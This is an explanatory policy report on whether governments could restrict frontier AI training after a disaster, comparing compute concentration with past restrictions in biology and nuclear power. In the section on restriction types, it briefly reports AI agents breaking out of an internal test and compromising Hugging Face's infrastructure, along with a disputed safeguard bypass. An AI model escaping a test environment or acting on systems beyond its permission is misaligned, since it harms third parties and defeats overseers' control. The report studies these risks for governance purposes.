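# Could governments stop frontier AI training after a disaster?

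## What is the argument about concentrated AI training?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, called frontier labs, train them by running a computation for weeks or months in a very large data center, on specialized chips that very few firms can make. Some AI policy researchers think this dependence on scarce chips and very large data centers gives governments unusual control over the technology, because they could restrict the training of new models as well as the sale and use of finished ones.

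In 2023, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity published an early popular version of the argument in the magazine Asterisk, proposing a registry of advanced chips and advance registration of large training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) developed the case at length. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by some of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, concedes that readers have reason to suspect a bias toward developers' interests.

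The argument matters most after an AI disaster, meaning an event in which an AI system causes or enables mass deaths or very large damage and the public widely recognizes its role. It is easy to confuse whether governments could restrict training after such an event with whether they would.

### Training, inference, weights and FLOP

A current AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units and numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. Before training, the weights hold nothing useful. The developer feeds the network text, cut into fragments called tokens, and has it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates how every weight contributed to the errors and adjusts it slightly to reduce them. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well, and its weights encode grammar, facts and a fair amount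 of skill. This stage is called pre-training. In the next stage, post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples or rewards it for good answers. The result is a file of weights that anyone who has it can copy.

Inference is running a finished model to get answers or actions. Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication. "Compute" means both this arithmetic and the hardware that does it.

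Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough figures to work through an example. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token, and its pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. That gives

6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

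A single chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, would need more than a century to pre-train Beam. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times as much as Beam's pre-training. That run would take the same chip almost 16,000 years, but a hundred thousand such chips running continuously could finish it in about two months.

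The number of chips a developer needs depends on the size of the training run and how long the developer is willing to wait. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, so a developer who wants much more compute has to add chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly as the weights change, so developers usually put them at one site with very fast connections.

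Running one copy of a model takes far less hardware than training it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, or 47 billion operations for Beam, which the chip above could do in well under a millisecond. Memory is the tighter limit. At one byte each, Beam's weights fill about 500 gigabytes, which a handful of data-center chips can hold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that may go into training a frontier model with the few that can run it; Sastry and colleagues had earlier allowed for perhaps a few dozen. Serving a mass market takes many more chips because it requires a great many copies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training.

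### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier capability needs very large training runs.
2. Such runs need hardware that few parties own and fewer still make.
3. Governments can find those parties and give them orders.
4. So, after an AI disaster, governments could restrict training itself, and not only the release of models.

Premise 1 rests mostly on what has worked so far. Researchers have found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls regularly as compute, data and model size grow. Labs have acted on them, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the premise is about the best models of the day, not every dangerous model. Heim and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations and predicted protein structures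 better than any human could. They also distinguish absolute from relative capability. Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach over time, but whoever can afford the biggest training run may still have the lead.

Premise 2 does not require labs to own their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a government could act on the cloud companies as well as the labs. The supply chain is even more concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer of advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. The premise also does not require frontier labs to hold most of the world's AI hardware, and they probably don't. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-supplied developers had under half of it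 at the end of 2025.

Sastry and colleagues support premise 3 by pointing out that chips are physical. Inspectors can count them, an owner can shut a user out by cutting the connection or the power, and a large cluster draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. Ideas and data lack these properties. As an example, they cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. They also acknowledge that a regulator who locates a data center still doesn't know what its chips are computing. Someone inside, usually the cloud company, would have to report that.

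The 2023 essay in Asterisk uses the closure of Silk Road, an illegal online market, to show how an order might work. The US government identified the data centers that hosted the site and forced a shutdown. It could perhaps do the same to a training run already under way.

### What a government might stop, and for how long

Research, training and deployment are separate activities, and a rule can stop one without touching the others.

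A rule on very large training runs could let much of a lab's research continue. Researchers look for better methods by thinking, publishing papers and running many experiments, most of them far smaller than the run that produces a flagship model. Epoch AI calculates that final training runs for released models took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

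Deployment is putting a finished model to use, either externally, for customers or the public, or internally, for the lab's own staff. When governments have intervened so far, they have targeted external deployment, which is easy to restrict. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that a disputed method for bypassing the safeguards prompted the order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until July 1. The government never published the directive, but by Anthropic's account it suspended access to two finished models, which is a restriction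 on deployment rather than training.

The difference matters for forecasting AI progress. Suppose governments responded to a disaster only by barring frontier labs from offering models to outsiders for a year. The labs could keep training. If Epoch AI's trend held, the largest training run at the end of that year would use about five times the compute of the largest at the start. The labs could move chips from serving customers to research and training, though they would also lose the income that pays for the chips. Anyone who judged progress by public releases would think it had stopped while the models inside the labs kept improving.

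Those models could do harm without reaching a customer. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that using a model inside a lab might be riskier than releasing it, since it can have more access there to private code and its own weights. Perez reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Barnett, one reason to act before a dangerous model exists is that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights across many chips and saved checkpoints, and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

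The simplest restriction on training is a short halt, an order to stop current runs and start no new ones for some weeks or months. To impose one, a regulator needs to know little more than whom to contact. But research can continue during the halt, and a lab that has saved its checkpoints can resume its runs from them afterward.

A lasting cap forbids any training run above a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP, until governments decide otherwise. In Barnett's sketch of an international cap, states would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and check one another's compliance. They would also have to restrict some research, because better methods would let developers do more and more below the cap. Barnett thinks some such limits would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. People could keep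 using existing models unless they were already catastrophically dangerous.

Under a licensing system, large training runs need official permission, which a government can attach conditions to, refuse or withdraw. Sastry and colleagues report that critics expect licensing to shut out new competitors, centralize power and give established companies influence over their own regulator. The three forms can also follow one another. For example, a government might halt training while it writes the rules for a license.

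### The contrast with biology

Frontier AI training is supposed to be easier to restrict than dangerous biology because it has a chokepoint, a stage that all producers must pass through and that few parties control. Gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties such as easier spread, needs skilled people and a suitable laboratory, and many institutions in many countries have both. Governments have mostly restricted funding for dangerous research or the products that come out of it, and the research has continued elsewhere. A rule applied at the chokepoint in AI training would reach a lab whether or not it took public money. Sastry and colleagues liken compute to uranium, a physical input that states already track and withhold.

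### Four ways the argument can fail

Three developments could remove governments' ability to restrict AI training, or most of the value of that ability. The remaining possibility is that governments keep the ability but don't use it.

Developers could move training abroad by building a data center in a country where the restriction does not apply, or just by renting chips there. Smuggling would have a similar effect, since chips without records are hard to find. Barnett also expects that some states might stockpile hardware if they see a ban coming.

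Smaller training runs could eventually produce the same capabilities. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods, cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 10²⁴ in a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest. Developers might also split a big run across many sites, each too small to attract attention. Or they could use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and takes far less compute than training the stronger one did.

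The restriction could come too late for models that have already been released. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall it. If an open-weight model were already capable enough to cause the next disaster, a rule on future training would not affect the copies in circulation, each of which needs only a few chips to run.

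Governments also might not act. AI companies would probably lobby against a restriction, and voters may by then depend on the products. Rival states may refuse the inspections that would let each trust the other to comply. In 2022, writers on AI risk were already debating whether even a warning shot, a harmful but survivable AI event, would persuade governments to do much.

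## Why has dangerous biology research been hard to stop?

Scientists and governments have tried several times since 1974 to halt experiments that might create dangerous organisms. Most of the halts were short or covered only part of the work. This is partly because the work is spread across many countries. An equally important reason is that restrictions in the United States have mostly been conditions on federal money, which do not bind a laboratory that someone else funds.

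### Many laboratories, ordinary equipment

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. At level 3 (BSL-3), staff enter through airlocks, and fans keep the air pressure low so that air leaks in rather than out. Level 4 (BSL-4) adds stricter isolation for pathogens such as Ebola, which are often lethal and hard to treat.

There is no international registry of these laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47.1% of them in the United States, and 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries. Other counts of BSL-4 laboratories are much lower. The World Health Organization (WHO) reported 43. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens not matched by biosafety and biosecurity* (2023) put the number at 69, including some that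 were planned or under construction, up from 59 two years before. Even one country's total can be uncertain. In 2008 US congressional auditors counted five BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, while the Federation of American Scientists listed twelve, three of them unfinished and two unconfirmed. For *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, tried to locate BSL-3 laboratories through their scientific papers because nobody had a full list.

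These figures are only a rough guide to how many places could do a forbidden experiment. Most BSL-3 laboratories would never try to make a virus spread more easily. But a reckless team could do some of the worrying work without high containment, which protects people from the experiment but is not needed for it to succeed.

Dangerous biology research mostly uses general-purpose equipment, such as incubators, centrifuges and machines that copy DNA. Techniques also spread fast, as they did in the early days of genetic engineering. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed history of that period. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with bacterial genes.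 He also planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step indefinitely after another biologist telephoned to object.

Berg's restraint did not hold back the field. In spring 1972 a doctoral student in San Francisco isolated an enzyme, EcoRI, that cuts DNA at a specific sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA cut the same way. Other laboratories soon had it. By mid-1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had used it to splice together two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, and put the result into *E. coli*. Any competent laboratory that knew of the method could copy it.

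By then molecular biologists worked across North America and Europe, and many Americans had trained in Paris. Fredrickson points out that scientists shared and checked one another's results internationally, while each country decided on funding and ethics for itself. So a government could refuse to pay for an experiment, but it was unlikely to stop the method from spreading to other countries.

### The recombinant DNA halt

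In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired for the US National Academy of Sciences asked scientists worldwide to hold off on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. One would have given bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The other would have joined the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee had no power to enforce this request. It also asked NIH for guidelines and called for an international meeting.

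About 150 molecular biologists, about 60 of them from outside the United States, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. On the last day they agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause, although they could easily have broken it. The field was small, its leaders knew one another, and many of them depended on the same few funders. NIH grants supported even some of the leading laboratories in Europe. But the pause lasted only seven months and didn't cover most genetic research, so researchers gave up little by keeping to it.

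NIH's guidelines, issued in June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. They bound institutions that took NIH money, but companies could choose whether to follow them. Congress debated bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. The guidelines still apply as a condition of NIH awards (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a general biohazard policy, which its *Request for Comment* (2026) describes as wider in scope and less strict about low-risk work. That policy would also be a condition of NIH support.

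Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory there, and in July 1976, after heated public hearings, the city council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 work for three months. The council later extended the halt while a board of local residents, most without scientific training, studied the risks. The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council made that an ordinance in February 1977. Unlike the federal guidelines, the ordinance covered companies as well as universities, but it applied only within the city.

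The best-known example of the NIH guidelines driving an experiment abroad is from 1978, when a Harvard group under Walter Gilbert wanted to clone the human insulin gene. The guidelines required P4 containment for this work, and hardly any American laboratory could provide it, so the group took its materials to a suitable laboratory at Porton Down, a British defense research site. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples.

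Gilbert's group was still regulated in Britain, which had its own oversight body for genetic engineering, and worked there under the containment that the American rules demanded. They lacked a suitable facility at home. They made a single short trip, and no large exodus followed. A rival group, made up of the young biotechnology company Genentech and its academic partners, found an easier way around the strictest rules on human DNA without leaving California. They built the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, so those rules did not apply. Genentech announced in September 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. In this case at least, changing the method did more to get around the restriction than changing the country.

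NIH began to loosen the guidelines substantially in 1979, and within a few years most recombinant DNA work needed only ordinary precautions. By then researchers had evidence that they had overestimated the danger. For example, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survives poorly in the human gut. The recombinant DNA halt ended mainly because the people who had asked for it stopped believing in the hazard, so it is weak evidence that such restrictions collapse through evasion. People are much less likely to stop believing in a hazard after an event that has killed many people.

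### Gain-of-function research and federal money

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in such work. The pause ended up lasting about a year. Both teams published their results during it, so other virologists could read how they had altered the virus.

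When the pause ended, researchers could resume in countries whose governments had settled on rules, but those with US funding had to wait for the US government to do the same. In May 2013 a team led by Chen Hualan in Harbin, China, reported making 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. China had its own influenza program, with its own scientists and money, so an American halt would not have reached it. The work is sometimes cited as a sign that restricted research moves abroad, but nobody had moved. Most of the evidence about gain-of-function research likewise shows work going on in parallel, and very little of it shows relocation.

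In October 2014, after a run of accidents in US government laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had failed to inactivate anthrax bacteria properly, and a CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild influenza strain with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory. The White House could only ask researchers with other sources of money to pause. NIH halted 21 projects and later let ten of them resume.

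The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. Only a few projects went through that review in its first years, including influenza work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, which the reviewers approved. Critics attributed the small number to a narrow definition that exempted surveillance and vaccine development. American funding gave the US government some influence over Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam, but such influence lasts only as long as a laboratory wants the money.

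The restrictions grew much harsher after COVID-19, although scientists still disagree about whether that pandemic began in a laboratory. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. In June, NIH told researchers it would end support for such projects in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend it for the rest. The permanent policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

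That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bars federal funding for research that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. The seven include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct one. The ban includes mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. An independent board must review any project that might have one of these outcomes and confirm that it falls outside the ban. Violators can lose their current funding and any new federal life sciences money for up to five years.

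As of late November 2026, the new system was not yet running at NIH. In July, NIH had told grantees in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency issued its own requirements. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for the review board and mid-November for the agencies' guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for the school's researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist, showed the flagged research as paused, and listed no NIH guidance. Some projects had by then been paused for well over a year. Control over funding is therefore a strong way to stop the research it reaches, and the government needed no new law to use it.

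Scientists object mostly to where the policy draws the line. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reported that the US government had paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, expected it to discourage all research on infectious disease. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported that the American Society for Microbiology also objected. The society prefers funding safer facilities and better training to forbidding research that helps detect and treat disease.

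This difficulty would exist under any legal power. A biologist often cannot know what an altered microbe will do before making it, so a rule on such research has to rely on experts' judgment about likely results. A rule on AI training could instead use the number of FLOP in a run, which officials can at least check, though it measures the run's size rather than its danger.

### What the funding lever misses

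The policy's main gap is that it prohibits only federally funded research. In a footnote, the US Government concedes that stopping all such research by US entities would take a new statute, and an interagency group is to look at options for privately funded work. A university that takes federal life sciences money must report any gain-of-function research it does with other funds, but the prohibition doesn't cover that research. The government strongly encourages institutions with no federal funding to adopt similar oversight and warns that ignoring it may count against future applications. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* says that oversight more generally has the same limit, because without legislation the government can only invite privately funded laboratories to take part.

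In 2022, researchers at Boston University gave an early strain of the COVID-19 virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant, and the hybrid killed most of the mice they infected. NIH officials said nobody had told them about the experiment beforehand. The university answered that it had paid for the work itself and so had no duty to clear it with NIH. It did have approval from the city's public health commission, which, like Cambridge in the 1970s, had authority over laboratories regardless of who funded them.

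Federal law can also bind every US laboratory, public or private. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it may possess certain listed pathogens and toxins, and it needs approval for some experiments on them. The 2026 policy does not change that program. But the program covers only what is on its list, and someone can start with an unlisted microbe. Congress could extend the licensing to gain-of-function research in general. It has not done so because of politics and because the research is hard to define, so its inaction does not show that such a law would fail.

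Biology has a partial chokepoint, because most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from a fairly small number of companies, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Harvard Medical School lists a November 2026 NIH rule that requires grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The requirement starts in July 2027, with a later date for benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory. One weakness is that the rule again binds only buyers with federal money. Another is that benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering from a company that would check the sequence.

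### Restrictions in biology that have held

If diffusion alone decided the matter, no restriction in biology would last. At least two have lasted fairly well.

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. In the mid-1970s, dozens of laboratories kept the virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England died of smallpox from a strain studied in a laboratory in the building where she worked. Her death added to the pressure on laboratories to give up their stocks, and by the mid-1980s only two sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, officially held any. The World Health Organization inspects both sites and must approve research with the live virus. This arrangement has lasted about forty years.

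Control of smallpox stocks has fallen short in three ways. In 2014, as Garbuglia and colleagues recount, forgotten vials of smallpox virus, decades old, were found in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. The Soviet Union, one of the two official holders, was responsible for a far more serious breach. According to scientists who later left the program, it was producing the virus as a weapon while it took part in the international arrangements. And in 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had used mail-order DNA to rebuild horsepox, a close relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature. The work cost about $100,000, paid by a private company. Controlling the stocks worked well while they were the only source of the virus, but improvements in DNA synthesis have made it less effective.

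Heritable genome editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. In the United States, Congress had already barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. Nobody may lawfully run such a trial without applying to the FDA, so the bar applies to private companies too. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since He's experiments.

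The restriction on embryo editing appears to have held even though the tools are cheap and fertility clinics are common. This is weaker evidence against the argument from diffusion than it looks, because few people have wanted it. The editing can cause unintended changes, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. A secret birth might also never come to light. Companies may be able to avoid the restriction by moving abroad. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up working on embryo editing, had considered doing it in the United Arab Emirates. Genome editing therefore suggests that a restriction can hold in a field where the tools are widespread as long as few people badly want what it forbids, which is little reassurance for anyone hoping to restrain a technology as profitable as AI.

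### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is easier for governments to control than laboratory biology. A reactor takes years to build on a visible site, needs fuel that governments track, and cannot lawfully run without a license. On March 28, 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and killed no one at the time, but it frightened the country.

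The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could act at once after the Three Mile Island accident because it already licensed every commercial reactor. Within weeks, the owners of other reactors from the damaged reactor's manufacturer had shut them down for changes under NRC orders. The NRC granted no new operating licenses for nearly a year and kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed until 1985. No utility could have evaded these orders by moving its reactor abroad or quietly building a smaller one. After the accident, the NRC did not authorize construction of an entirely new reactor until 2012.

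The Three Mile Island accident did less to end the growth of American nuclear power than people sometimes claim. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs and interest rates had risen. The accident made new reactors an even worse investment. Dozens of reactors already under construction still opened, and the number operating in the United States kept rising until about 1990. The case is good evidence that a regulator with a licensing system can stop particular machines quickly, but much weaker evidence that an accident can end an industry that is still making money.

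The halt also applied only to civilian reactors in the United States. France, which had committed heavily to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, opened dozens of reactors in the 1980s. The United States kept making and testing nuclear weapons, and its Navy kept running reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. The NRC had no authority over the weapons program, and the accident gave neither superpower a reason to stop competing.

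### What separates the cases

Research is easier to stop when it happens at only a few sites, but the number of sites matters most when someone is determined to break the rule. Shutting a few reactors was easier than policing 3,515 laboratories would be, and smallpox became manageable once only two sites held the virus. But several hundred molecular biologists kept to the 1974 pause without anyone enforcing it.

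Cheating is harder when outsiders can see the inputs and results. Inspectors can find a reactor from the road, but a gain-of-function experiment looks much like routine virology, even to a visitor in the laboratory. Biology accidents are also hard to see. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, and they think the true number is higher because laboratories often don't have to report them.

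Researchers' dependence on public money explains much of the American record. NIH could freeze projects within weeks because it funded them, but it had no such hold over a private company or a foreign government. Withholding public money would have almost no effect on frontier labs, which get most of their funding from investors and customers. A government would need the power to give labs orders or require licenses, like the NRC's. The AI industry's concentration makes such a power easier to use but doesn't provide it.

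A city council, Congress or the NRC can use these powers only within its own jurisdiction. In biology, more than nine in ten countries with a BSL-3 laboratory have no guidelines for research that could also be used as a weapon, according to a count that Garbuglia and colleagues cite. Still, only a little of the restricted work in these cases is known to have moved to escape a rule. More often, another country was already doing it, or researchers at home found a method that the rule did not cover. Predictions about whether AI training would move abroad should therefore distinguish work that relocates from parallel programs that a restriction never covered.

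Military value is the hardest of the five to overcome. The Soviet Union secretly broke the smallpox arrangement, and nuclear weapons work continued after Three Mile Island without needing to be secret. Heritable genome editing has almost no military use, and it has stayed rare. Some writers on AI predict that governments would fail to restrict AI because gain-of-function research survived COVID-19. Military value gives a more specific reason to doubt that governments would succeed. A state that thinks frontier models will decide its security may exempt its own training even while it shuts down everyone else's.

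## How concentrated are the labs, data centers and chips behind frontier AI?

A frontier training run depends on the lab, the owner of its data center, and the firms that design chips, make their parts and build chipmaking machines. Few companies work at each stage, but they are based in several countries, and no government has authority over all of them.

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their rated performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies a total of about 20 million.

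### Labs and chip owners

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. These are Epoch AI's median estimates, and some are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five labs used about 6.1 million, about 30% of the world's total, and Epoch AI thinks the top labs' share could rise a lot within a few years.

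All five labs belong to American companies, so the US government has authority over each of them, although it may still need a law that lets it stop a training run. Britain also has some authority over DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The Chinese government has authority over Chinese labs.

Ownership of the chips is more concentrated than their use. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

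An order to the owners of data centers and chips would reach most labs. SpaceXAI owns most of the hardware it uses, and it now also rents chips to Anthropic and Google. But a company's chips may be outside its home country. When an American company builds a data center in Malaysia, both governments have some authority over it.

### The largest sites and what a training run needs

As of late 2026, Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers whose computing hardware can together draw 15.7 gigawatts. With cooling and other overhead, the total is 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. Most of the sites are in the United States, including fifteen in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

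AI chips are less concentrated by site than by owner. Barnett, citing a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues, writes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance. Epoch AI's figures only partly support this. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's database at its launch in November 2025 held about 15% of the chips delivered worldwide. The current list covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute (range 30% to 79%). The remainder could be in large sites that Epoch AI hasn't catalogued or in many small ones. A regulator would therefore find it easier to start with five owners than with a hundred or more sites.

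To see what these sites can do, take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer might get 40% of that. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

About 29,000 H100 chips could finish the training run in 100 days. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a rule of thumb that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so the run would need about 40 megawatts.

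The table shows the same calculation for the five sites with the most compute and, for comparison, a Huawei site. The Huawei figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 2.0 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 2.8 |
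| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 3.5 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 3.8 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 3.8 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 36 |

The last column assumes that a whole site works on one run at 40% of its rated speed. Several users often share a site, and much of it may be serving customers, so a run could take longer. But the 10¹⁵ figure is for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, so the times and chip counts could be about half as large.

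Colossus 2, one of the largest sites of 2026, has about 50 times as many H100-equivalents as the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. In 100 days it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. With newer, more efficient chips like those in Colossus 2, the computing hardware for the example run would draw only about 25 megawatts.

Epoch AI finds that the most compute at any single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin is the biggest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

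### Chip designers, factories and their suppliers

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's own designs provide much of the rest. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at over 90%, but their figure is older and covers only GPUs, so it leaves out Google's chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and the smaller designer AMD are all American, so the US government could order any of them to stop deliveries.

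All four rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their processors. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins each processor to its memory with very dense wiring. Taiwan's government has direct authority over most of TSMC's factories. The United States has authority over the company's plants in Arizona. It also has some influence over the rest, because TSMC depends on American equipment and software.

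A government that wanted to stop AI chip production would do better to target packaging than processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so shutting down all advanced processor production would hit those too. But the four take 80–85% of TSMC's output of the type of packaging that AI chips need.

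SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make almost all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. By the second half of 2025, the four American designers were buying nearly the whole supply. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. South Korea could cut off supply from two of the three producers, and the United States could cut off supply from the third.

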